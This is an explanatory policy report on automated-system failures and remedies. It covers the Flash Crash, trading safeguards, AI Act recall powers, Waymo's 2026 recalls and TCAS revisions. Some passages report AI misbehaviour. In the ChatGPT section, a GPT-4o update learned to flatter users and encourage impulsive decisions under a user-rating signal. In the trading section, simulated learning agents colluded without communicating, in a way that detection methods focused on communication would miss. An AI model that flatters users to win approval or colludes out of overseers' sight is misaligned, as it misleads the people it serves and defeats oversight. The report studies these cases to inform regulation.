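It is much less clear that Sarao caused the crash. He canceled the large orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest fall, though he kept placing smaller ones until 2:45. Aldrich and colleagues found little or no relationship between a surplus of orders far from the current price and where the price went next. They considered it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash, but couldn't rule out that some algorithm had reacted to them. The consent order finds only that Sarao "contributed to an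 extreme order book imbalance", and because he settled, no trial tested that finding.

The evidence best supports the official account, which gives the shortage of buyers more weight than its critics' summaries suggest. An investigator would record Sarao's orders as noncompliant. The 75,000-contract order matters more to the explanation, and there the investigator should find that no requirement applied, since no rule obliged the seller to set a price limit. The investigator could not go much further because, as Aldrich and colleagues point out, researchers have no access to the specifications of the algorithms trading that day.

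Researchers also disagree about what ended the fall. Many credit the five-second pause. But Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large index fund had been increasingly delayed since about the start of the crash, and that prices began to recover soon after the delay reached 90 seconds and the data feed started marking the reports as late. They called this finding preliminary. The disagreement matters because regulators took the pause as evidence that halting a market works and based their next safeguards on it.

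### From halts to price bands

In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute trading halt for any S&P 500 stock whose price had changed by 10 percent within five minutes. The halt began only after a trade at the extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could trigger it.

In April 2011 the exchanges proposed a replacement called limit up-limit down, which they began to introduce in 2013. According to the SEC, it prevents trades outside set price bands and adds pauses to allow for more fundamental price changes. The bands follow a reference price, normally the average price over the previous five minutes. Trades in the largest companies' shares usually had to stay within 5% of the reference price, so if it was $40, nobody could trade below $38 or above $42. The bands were wider for most smaller companies and near the start and end of the day. If the market stays at one of these limits for 15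 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. With these limits and pauses, a share like Accenture could no longer fall to a cent within minutes.

The bands were severely tested on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that the SEC counted 1,278 trading halts that day. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and are themselves traded on an exchange. About 80 percent of exchange-traded products had no halts.

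A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because dealers buy the fund when it is cheaper than the shares it holds and sell those shares. That morning, other safeguards kept nearly half of the funds' underlying securities from trading when the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened. Dealers had to guess what the funds were worth and offered less for them. Missing prices explain only part of what happened, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung widely even though all the Nasdaq shares had opened on time.

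The halts then made some funds even harder to price. While a fund is halted, investors can't see what others would pay for it, and dealers can't push its price back up by buying it when it is underpriced. SEC Chair Mary Jo White told an investor committee that some funds had traded well below the value of their holdings, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

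ICI, the trade association for American investment funds, argued that the limit up-limit down rules "did work" and blamed the way exchanges reopened trading. The exchanges had no common procedure. One held an auction and would reopen only if the resulting price fell within a set distance of the last price. Some kept investors' orders during a halt, and some returned them. If the exchange where a fund was listed couldn't reopen it within 10 minutes, other exchanges could resume trading without waiting for the auction. These exchanges had few orders on hand, so trades could easily move the price to the edge of a band again.

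ICI is persuasive about the reopening, but the rule "did work" only in the sense that it met its specification. It stopped trades outside the bands, as its designers intended. They also wanted trading to resume at sensible prices, which they assumed was possible because dealers could value each security and an exchange could reopen it promptly. Both assumptions failed for hundreds of funds on the same morning.

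The exchanges and the SEC changed the rule in stages:

- In 2016 they changed the first reference price of the day for a security that has no opening trade. The rule had used the midpoint between the best buying and selling quotes, which can be far from any sensible price early in the morning. If the quotes are $10 and $50, the midpoint is $30, even if the share closed at $40 the day before. The amended rule uses the previous day's closing price.
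- In January 2017 the SEC's *Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* extended every pause until the listing exchange has reopened the security, even if that takes more than 10 minutes. The exchanges also adopted a common auction procedure, which widens the range of acceptable reopening prices in steps.

The SEC made the rule permanent in 2019. The amendments deal with misleading reference prices and disorderly reopenings, but they can't supply the prices of shares that haven't opened. They may also make an investor who urgently needs to sell wait longer.

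### What trading firms must check

Besides price bands, which apply to everyone in a market, there are rules for individual firms. The US market access rule, which Knight Capital breached in 2012, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset limits or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The rule covers securities, so it would not have applied to the E-mini. The CFTC proposed detailed controls and testing for futures algorithms in 2015, but withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted broad principles for exchanges instead.

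The European Union has gone further since 2018. A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market before using it, and check that it works properly with the exchange's systems. Every year, the firm must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. It must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders.

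These controls are good at catching mistakes. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the trader canceled the rest after an algorithm had sold $1.4 billion, which briefly pushed down several European markets. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million because stronger controls would have stopped the whole order.

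The seller in 2010 wanted to sell 75,000 contracts and could afford to, so the sale contained no mistake of this kind. The algorithm divided the sale into small orders near the market price, and each would probably have passed a check on its size and price.

Testing the algorithm might not have revealed the danger either. Firms often test by replaying recorded market data, but the recorded traders can't respond to the algorithm's orders. If the recorded volume is 20,000 contracts a minute, the algorithm sells a steady 1,800. In a stress test with twice the volume, it sells 3,600, as specified. The feedback between its selling and the market's volume appears only if the test includes other traders who resell what they buy. A firm has to guess how those traders will behave because its competitors keep their strategies secret.

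The firm would also need to know who else is in the market. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the probability of another flash crash depended on the ratio of fast traders to longer-term investors. No single firm controls that ratio, and it can change within minutes. An exchange or regulator could in principle test many firms' algorithms together, but the firms would have to hand over valuable code and keep the submitted copies up to date.

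Kill switches have a similar weakness. Stopping a faulty algorithm protects the firm and everyone else, but if many firms stop sound algorithms at once because prices look strange, the market loses buyers it needs, as it did at 2:45 pm on May 6, 2010. Market-wide safeguards, such as price bands, are therefore necessary even if every firm's own controls work.

### Learning agents that collude without communicating

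The programs in the Flash Crash visibly harmed the market within minutes. Programs that learn their own strategies could also harm it slowly, by competing less than they should. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied this possibility in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*.

In the simulated market, a few informed traders have access to an asset's true value. Other participants trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders. Each informed trader is a separate program that uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It estimates the long-run profit from each possible order in each situation, usually chooses the order with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and updates its estimates from the results. The programs cannot communicate, and their designers did not program them to cooperate.

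A simplified example shows what traders could gain by cooperating. Two traders know that a share is worth 12 cents more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by one cent.

| What the two traders do | Shares each buys | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|
| Compete | 4,000 | $160 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | $180 |
| One holds back and the other does not | 3,000 and 4,500 | $135 and $202.50 |

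Both earn more if they hold back, but either can then gain by buying more, so economists expect such restraint to break down. Holding back also makes prices less accurate. In the example, the price ends 6 cents below the share's true value if they hold back, compared with 4 cents if they compete.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji measured collusion by comparing the programs' profits (π) with the profits they would earn by competing (πᴺ) and as a perfect cartel (πᴹ):

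Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

The result is 0 under full competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. In the example, a profit of $174 each would give 0.7. The simulated programs regularly earned more than the competitive level, and they did so in two ways.

When there was little unrelated trading, the programs learned to punish one another. They had no access to one another's orders, but if one program bought too much, the price moved further than it should have. The others responded by trading aggressively for a while, which made the excess buying unprofitable, and then returned to restrained trading.

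When there was a lot of unrelated trading, prices were too noisy to reveal who had cheated, yet profits stayed high because of a flaw in how the programs learned. Large orders have more variable results than small ones. After a run of bad luck, a program underestimates the value of large orders and stops choosing them, so it rarely gets the results that would correct its estimate. After a run of good luck, it keeps choosing them, and the estimate soon comes back down. Because the programs all learn in the same way, they all drift towards small orders. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of punishing cheaters.

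Testing any one of these programs would reveal nothing wrong, because each program makes money, stays within its limits and sends no messages to competitors. US antitrust law generally prohibits agreements to restrain competition, but there may be no agreement here. Regulators who look for communication between firms would miss both kinds of collusion. Looking for punishment would still miss the kind that comes from biased learning.

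These simulations were much simpler than a real stock market. A few programs, all using the same basic method, learned over more than a million rounds in a market whose rules never changed. Real firms use different and more complex methods, new competitors arrive, and a strategy that works one month may fail the next. Any of these could disrupt the learning. But firms that buy similar models or train on similar data might share the same biases, which would make collusion easier.

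As of late 2026 there seems to be no published evidence that learning algorithms have colluded in a real securities market. The closest evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and three other economists found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms, but not if only one had. They had to infer which stations used the software from changes in pricing patterns. The same research would be harder in a stock market, because outsiders usually can't see which firm placed an order, let alone which algorithm. The lack of evidence is therefore only weak reassurance. Regulators are better placed than academics to look for collusion, because they can obtain trading records by account.

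## Deciding whether to restrict, withdraw or recall a compliant system

Stock exchanges can automatically halt trading in a share and try to reopen it five minutes later. Cars, medical devices and language models rarely have an equivalent, so when one of them causes harm, someone has to decide whether to stop it, how widely, and when to restart it. Compliance alone seldom decides the question, because American and European law lets authorities act against a dangerous product even if it meets every standard. It is harder to decide how soon to act on limited evidence and to tell whether a fix has worked.

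### Powers that do not depend on a breach

American car makers must recall vehicles with a safety-related defect. In a 1975 case about General Motors trucks whose wheels broke, a federal appeals court held that vehicles have a defect if a significant number of them fail in normal operation. The number need only be more than trivial, and it includes failures from misuse that the maker could foresee.

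The court was considering parts that break in some vehicles but not others, whereas a software fault is present in every car running that software. When Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in 2026 because they might drive into floodwater, it described a single event and reported that 100 percent of the vehicles had the defect.

A maker has five working days to report a defect to NHTSA after determining that it affects safety. Because the deadline runs from the maker's decision rather than the first accident, a company has a reason to put off deciding. NHTSA holds that a maker can't escape the deadline by declining to draw a conclusion the evidence clearly supports, but it can take years to prove what a company should have known. In 2014 General Motors paid a $35 million penalty for reporting faulty ignition switches late, when some of its staff had known about them for roughly a decade. If a maker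 refuses to recall a vehicle, NHTSA can order a recall, but only after an investigation, an initial decision and a chance for the maker to respond.

The FDA sorts recalls of medical products into three classes. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III covers products that are unlikely to harm anyone. A maker that corrects a device to reduce a health risk must generally tell the FDA within 10 working days, even if the device broke no rule.

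The FDA can order a recall if it finds a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious harm or death. It first orders the maker to stop distributing the device and to tell users to stop using it, then offers a hearing before it requires a recall. The agency has seldom used this power. A biased pulse oximeter might never meet this standard, since doctors rarely learn that a misleading reading led to a death.

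### Article 82 of the EU AI Act

European lawmakers wrote a provision for exactly this situation. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, when they comply with the AI Act but still present a risk. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 82* sets out this procedure:

1. A national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, evaluates the system and consults the relevant national body that protects fundamental rights.
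2. If the authority finds that the system complies but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it must require the operator to remove the risk "without undue delay". It may set a deadline.
3. The provider or other operator must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU, including those in other member states.
4. The member state immediately tells the Commission and the other member states which system is affected, where it came from, what the risk is, and what measures it has taken and for how long.
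5. The Commission consults the member states and operators concerned, decides whether the measures are justified, and proposes others if necessary. It sends its decision to them and informs the remaining member states.

An authority that has made this finding must act, even though the system complies. The article doesn't mention recalls, but the "appropriate measures" it requires could include a recall, a software update or a limit on use. The article requires that no risk remain, but the Act takes its definition of risk from general EU product law, which counts only risks beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's use. This definition makes the article workable, since hardly any useful system could be free of all risk. However, two countries may disagree about what is acceptable, and the Commission has no fixed deadline for settling the disagreement.

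Having to establish that the system complies could also cause delay. After months of work, international experts could not easily tell whether Boeing had fully demonstrated the 737 MAX's compliance. A different article covers systems that break the rules and leads to similar corrective measures, so an authority unsure which article applies would do well to ask the operator to limit the system voluntarily while it finds out.

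Article 82 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it will have little effect until the Act's high-risk rules apply, because authorities have no high-risk requirements against which to find a system compliant. The EU's 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules on which systems are high-risk and what they must do. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as many medical devices. The Act also leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own legislation, so Article 82 would not cover a driverless taxi.

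### From containment to resumption

Whoever decides has to compare the suspected fault with whatever people will use instead. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, h the number of injuries a week it would cause, and r the number of injuries a week that the system otherwise prevents compared with its replacement. Stopping the system reduces expected injuries if

p × h > r

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a system has a fault that would cause five injuries a week, and that its replacement would cause half an injury a week more than the system would without the fault. Leaving the system running adds one expected injury a week and stopping it adds half of one, so it is right to stop it even though it probably has no fault. If the fault can arise only on freeways, where the system provides a tenth of its benefit, keeping it off freeways removes the whole risk from the fault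 and adds only 0.05 injuries a week.

In the first hours of containing harm, speed usually matters most because a pause is easy to reverse. The main exception is a system that people cannot safely do without. In June 2021, Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because foam inside them could break down and patients might inhale the particles. The FDA told people who relied on the company's ventilators not to stop using them before talking to a doctor. Haste can also make things worse, as when Knight Capital's engineers removed working code and left the faulty code in place. The team should at least know which version it is restoring, and copy the faulty software and its logs before overwriting them.

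When deciding which versions of a system to restrict, withdraw or recall, it is safer to start with every version that might have the fault and narrow the scope as evidence shows that some are unaffected. Starting too narrowly leaves dangerous products in use. Keeping the scope too broad takes away safe ones, and people who receive warnings that don't concern them may ignore the next.

Limiting a system's use gives time to repair it, but the limit must not rely on the assumption that has just failed. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault and let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The instructions still depended on the pilots' reactions. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed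 before the new software was ready.

Engineers can fix a fault quickly and fairly safely by going back to an earlier version that lacked it. If the fault was there from the start, they have to write a new fix, and a hurried change can create another hazard. Waymo's school-bus fault itself came from an update. A good interim limit on the system removes much of the pressure to hurry.

To validate a fix, engineers should first run their tests on the preserved faulty version. If that version passes, the tests can't show that the fix works. Evidence from real use takes longer to gather. By the rule of three, a clean record is fairly good evidence of improvement once the system has run long enough that the old software would have caused about three incidents. If the old software would have caused only one on average, there is a 37 percent chance of a clean record even if the fix did nothing.

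Bringing a system back into service in stages limits the harm if the fix fails, but a small trial may include too few difficult cases to show whether the fix works. It helps to decide in advance what would justify stopping the system again, because a company that has just restored a service will be reluctant to withdraw it.

### Waymo's floods and construction zones

Waymo had to make these decisions repeatedly in 2026.

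| | Flooded roads (26E026) | Freeway construction zones (26E035) | Closed freeway lanes (26E086) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,791 | 3,871 | 4,488 |
| Events listed | 20 April | 11 April to 18 May | 1 October to 9 November |
| Limit on operation | 20 April | After the April events, and again from 19 May | From 11 November in California, then everywhere |
| Recall | Decided 24 April | Decided 8 June | Filed 19 November |
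| Permanent fix | Still in development in May | Installed 16 to 29 June | Still in development in late November |

The flood recall began with an incident on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a form Waymo completed, an empty car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later.

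Waymo described the recalled product as its driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026". The cars were still running software that might not stop for a flood, but Waymo no longer allowed them to drive where it expected one. In the notation K, S ⊢ R, Waymo left the specification S alone and changed the conditions in which the cars had to be safe. The change was quick, but its success depended on predicting where water would collect. On 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo in a letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), to file an amended report describing the actual remedy.

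The construction-zone recall took much longer. One car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones from the next lane into closed lanes, and the committee restricted freeway driving again the following day. On 1 June the Safety Board asked for more information, and on 8 June it decided on a recall.

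The cars in Phoenix had missed signs at planned closures, and the first measures dealt mainly with closures of that kind. Those measures did not prevent entry into a construction zone in the Bay Area, where the software either failed to recognize the zone or gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

Waymo reported the recall before it had a remedy. The rules allow this, and it lets a manufacturer warn the public sooner. A version of the form that NHTSA dated 17 June describes the planned fix only in general terms. The amended version of 2 July, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes software that recognizes construction zones better, ranks them above other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June, and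 had updated every car by 29 June.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the automated-vehicle engineer Philip Koopman objects that Waymo has three times kept operating after a quick fix, for floods, school buses and construction zones, and more incidents followed each time. He argues that it is very hard to track every hazard well enough to steer a fleet around it. He also complains that each recall came only after prominent news coverage and several earlier events. That fits the construction zones better than the floods, for which Waymo reported one event and decided on a recall within four days. His main criticism is still persuasive, and what happened in the autumn supports it.

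In November Waymo filed another recall, for cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Its report to NHTSA lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three more cars entered lanes marked off with cones on 9 November, according to the same filing (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes three cars entering a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It is unclear whether the filing and the DMV describe separate events or give different dates for the same one.

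The June fix may have worked for a while. The spring incidents fell on three separate days within 38 days, so by the rule of three, a similar amount of freeway driving without an incident would have been fairly good evidence of improvement. The first incident on the autumn list came 14 weeks after freeway service resumed. If the summer was free of incidents, the fix would have passed such a test, but cars still entered closed lanes again. Later software, new kinds of closure or newer cars could explain this. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November one also covers the sixth. Evidence that a fix works therefore becomes unreliable when the software, the vehicles or the roads change.

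On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It found that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. It also cited a car that had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV added the restriction to Waymo's operating permit, so it did not have to prove a defect or wait for Waymo to decide on a recall. The DMV can restrict a permit much faster than NHTSA can order a recall, but the restriction applies only in California. Waymo then voluntarily suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

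Waymo pointed out that the freeway incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. That is only partly reassuring. If each of the 11 incidents in the autumn filing had carried a 24 percent chance of a collision, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of no collisions at all. The true risk may be far lower, but road workers have little protection from a car at freeway speed.

Waymo also claims that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If so, taking the whole fleet off the road could cause more injuries than it prevented. But an average over all driving can hide poor performance in construction zones, just as a pulse oximeter's average error can hide poor performance in some patients. The crash figure is also a weak argument against a limit that applies only to freeways, since the cars could still use other roads.

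ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must provide sufficient evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to the state's freeways. The state has given no timeline. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo plans to continue testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. This is a sensible way to gather evidence, provided Waymo counts every time the specialist has to step in.

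Waymo filed another recall on the same day as the one for closed lanes. One of its cars had been following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked the officer, and a collision followed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had finished the update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

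### Rolling back a hosted language model

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can withdraw it faster than Waymo can update its cars. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. No outside body had certified the update, but it had passed OpenAI's own release tests, and a small trial suggested users liked it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

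Users soon found that the model praised bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the problem, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, combined with other changes, had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

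No requirement covered flattery, and the acceptance measure made the problem worse. People often like flattery, so a trial measuring whether users preferred the new model could score it as an improvement. OpenAI was right to consider its testers' impressions, but it had no agreed way to let them outweigh good scores.

The rollback was easy because OpenAI controlled every copy, had kept the previous version, and knew from long use how that version behaved. The replacement risk was therefore small, but it is larger when a company withdraws a model that people have come to rely on. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many users objected that it restored the older model for paying customers within days. A rollback also can't undo the effects of advice that people have already followed.

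### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behavior. If a developer publishes them, anyone can copy the file and run the model on their own computer. The developer can't switch those copies off or replace them, and usually doesn't know who has them. People also make new models by training the weights further, merging them with others or compressing them. These new models may still have the original's fault, even if they have different names.

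Car recalls are incomplete too, because some owners ignore the letters. But a car maker can find most owners through vehicle registrations, and a dealer can repair the car. No similar registry or repair network exists for model weights. In August 2024 the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but other people kept sharing their copies.

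The developer can still publish a warning and a corrected version, and ask Hugging Face and similar sites to remove or label the old one. Companies that offer the model as a hosted service can switch to the new version, which may protect many ordinary users, but people who want the dangerous behavior are the least likely to switch.

Open weights have some advantages after a failure. Outside researchers can keep the exact version, reproduce the fault and test a repair without the developer's permission. A hospital that runs its own copy also won't have its model changed unexpectedly. But these advantages don't stop a harmful copy from running. A developer who expects to need a recall could offer the model only as a hosted service at first and publish the weights after a period of real use. This would catch common faults, though probably not rare ones or those that appear only after further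 training.

### What a recall rule for AI would need

A recall rule for AI should apply to dangerous behavior whether or not the system meets its specification, and the reporting period should start with an event that the company can't postpone, such as the day it limits a system's operation for safety reasons. Under such a rule, Waymo would probably have had to report the construction-zone problem before the seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May. Companies might hesitate to impose limits, however, if doing so exposed them to bad publicity. A short confidential report, followed by public notice if the problem recurs or the risk is serious, would reduce that reluctance, but road workers and other people at risk would learn of the hazard later.

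The company would also have to record what was running and when. For a language model, the record would include the weights, the standing instructions, the safety filters and the tools it can use, since a change to any of them can cause or correct a fault. For a driving system, it would include the limits on where and when the system may operate, because in the flood recall those limits were the only difference between the recalled product and the corrected one. Developers should also record which models they have built from others, so that when they find a fault in one model, they can trace it to the models built from it.

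Waymo had nobody else to notify when it recalled its cars, because it owned them all, but a developer whose model runs inside thousands of other companies' products needs an up-to-date list of those companies. A useful notice would identify the affected versions, describe the dangerous behavior and how to detect it, and suggest a temporary limit on use. Deployers may need time to test the replacement, because a model that behaves better in general can still break a product built around the old one. But if the hazard is serious, the developer should be able to withdraw the old version without waiting for them.

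Existing rules are weakest at requiring proof that a fix keeps working. In its letter on the flood recall, NHTSA reminded Waymo that it must file eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. Such reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy. That is useful when owners have to bring their cars to a dealer, but a company that updates its own fleet can reach 100 percent within days, whether or not the remedy works. Regulators should instead ask how often the system encountered the hazard and how often it behaved dangerously, before and after the fix, and require the company to repeat the original failure tests on every later release.

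## Revising the specification after the harm

A recall deals with products already in use, but if the specification stays as it was, the next maker can certify a product with the same gap. Turning an accident into a new requirement takes five steps:

1. State the assumption that failed as a general claim about the world. At Warsaw, the claim was that a landed aircraft has its weight on both main landing-gear legs.
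2. Write a condition that a tester can check, giving the circumstances, what the system must do and how soon.
3. Check the new condition against the existing requirements, and decide which takes priority if they conflict.
4. Set the acceptance measure so that a good average can't hide failures in the cases that prompted the revision.
5. Decide what happens to products already approved under the old specification.

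Engineers and regulators went through all five with TCAS II, a system that helps airliners avoid mid-air collisions. They took almost 16 years to go from finding a flaw to requiring its correction on Europe's existing aircraft.

### The collision at Überlingen

TCAS II exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. When another aircraft is about 25 to 30 seconds from its closest approach, TCAS can tell the pilot to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry it, the units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

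On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany on crossing courses. The one controller at work in the Zurich control room was covering two workstations and noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who didn't know about the TCAS commands and repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended until they collided about 35 seconds later, killing all 71 people on board.

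Germany's accident investigator, the BFU, found no sign that TCAS had malfunctioned. It named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against TCAS as the immediate causes. The Tupolev crew's manual prohibited maneuvers against a TCAS command, but it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and listed the response to a "climb" command as a recommendation. The BFU counted these contradictions, along with unclear international rules, among the underlying causes.

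In October 2002 the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, changed its procedures the following year. This quickly removed the contradiction, but it still relied on pilots to obey. *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (Chabert and Drévillon, 2008), a study for EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organization, assumed that pilots would not respond to 20 percent of commands, in line with what airlines had observed.

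### Why TCAS did not reverse its commands

The designers of early versions of TCAS assumed that pilots would obey its commands, so two units could not change their commands after coordinating them. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) reports that this assumption turned out to be false. Version 7.0, which both aircraft carried at Überlingen, could therefore reverse the commands during an encounter. A reversal could have sent the Boeing up while the Tupolev continued down, but the system never issued one.

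EUROCONTROL's pilot briefing *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) explains that version 7.0 would not reverse a command while two aircraft converging in altitude stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. At Überlingen, the two aircraft were on crossing courses and stayed at almost the same altitude as each other while descending. Chabert's *SIR Final Report* (2004) concluded that "TCAS operated according to its specification" but that the reversal feature had not achieved its purpose. In the notation K, S ⊢ R, the false assumption in K was that aircraft needing a reversal would be at least 100 feet apart in altitude.

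EUROCONTROL's analysts had discovered this flaw in simulations in early 2000. They then found real examples over Japan, Belgium, France and Germany, all before the collision at Überlingen.

### Writing version 7.1

The analysts proposed their first correction in 2000. A TCAS unit would check whether its own aircraft was moving against its command and, if so, reverse the command. But only the unit with the lower transponder address could start a reversal, so the correction helped only if the disobedient pilot was flying the aircraft with that unit. It would have worked in about half of cases, and it made one type of encounter worse.

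The version that Chabert described in 2004 added a second test. Each unit predicts how far apart in altitude the aircraft will be at their closest approach. If the predicted separation stays dangerously small for several checks in a row, the unit can start a reversal even if its own pilot is obeying.

Chabert measured the improvement with a risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. When one pilot ignored TCAS, the revision lowered this ratio from 19.0 to 16.8 percent in a simulation of European traffic. The change looks small because few of the simulated encounters needed a reversal. As with pulse oximeters, the average was a poor measure of performance in the cases that mattered. The engineers therefore also replayed four real encounters, including Überlingen, and found that the new logic could have helped.

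Version 7.1 also replaced the confusing alert "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, though its wording didn't specify this. Several airlines found that crews responded the wrong way to nearly 5 percent of these alerts. In 2003 the crew of an Airbus A320 over France received one while climbing at about 3,300 feet per minute and increased their climb rate to more than 6,000. They overshot their assigned altitude by 1,200 feet and passed within 300 feet vertically and 0.8 nautical miles horizontally of another A320.

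The confusing alert had replaced an earlier one, "reduce climb, reduce climb", because some pilots heard only "climb". Version 7.1 says "level off, level off". One respondent thought this change was unnecessary, in a comment published in 2010 by EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The respondent blamed aircraft that showed TCAS guidance only on the vertical speed indicator and said Boeing's current displays had no such problem. Chabert and Drévillon agreed that some displays were misleading, but a clear instruction helps pilots whatever display they have.

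### Thirteen years after the collision

| Date | Event | Years since the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000 | Analysts find the reversal flaw | |
| Summer 2001 | The US standards committee for TCAS dissolves | |
| July 2002 | Collision at Überlingen | 0 |
| April 2004 | The committee meets again | 1.8 |
| June 2008 | The committee approves the version 7.1 standard | 5.9 |
| December 2009 | Europe adopts a matching equipment standard | 7.4 |
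| December 2011 | The European Commission adopts a binding regulation | 9.5 |
| March 2012 | New aircraft must carry version 7.1 | 9.7 |
| December 2015 | Existing aircraft must carry it | 13.4 |

Chabert and Drévillon estimated that the two flaws would cause one collision every three years in European airspace, more than 25 times the tolerable rate. With version 7.1 on every aircraft, they expected one every 12 years. Each year of delay therefore cost

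1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4

of an expected collision. Over the seven and a half years between the standard and the final deadline, that comes to almost two collisions, or fewer if many airlines upgraded early.

Europe had no other collision of this kind between Überlingen and March 2012. At the estimated rate, a gap that long had only about a 4 percent chance of occurring, so the estimate was probably too high. Clearer rules for pilots may have helped prevent collisions. But even a fifth of the estimated rate would have been about five times what regulators considered tolerable.

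The delay was partly due to nobody being in charge. After version 7.0, the FAA closed its TCAS program office and the United States stopped monitoring how the system performed. The committee that could change the standard no longer existed when European analysts needed it. Engineering also took time because the first correction worked in only half of cases and testers kept finding side effects in later drafts.

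The delay after 2008 is harder to justify. According to FlightGlobal, the researchers wanted the transition to start as soon as possible and warned that even a two-year delay would seriously reduce the benefit. But the European equipment standard took another 18 months, and guidance on certifying installations followed in March 2011, according to the ATM Master Plan. EASA consulted on the regulation in spring 2010 and received 175 comments. European authorities could have drafted the regulation while the committee was finishing the standard.

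The European Commission accepted in the regulation that every aircraft needed the new software "as soon as practically possible", but said industry needed a realistic time to adapt, given the availability of equipment. Chabert and Drévillon had considered 2011 and 2013 as end dates for the transition and called 2013 late. The Commission allowed until 2015, and ICAO until 2017. US exchanges proposed a replacement for their trading halts within a year of the Flash Crash, partly because they could change their own systems, while the aviation change required refitting thousands of aircraft.

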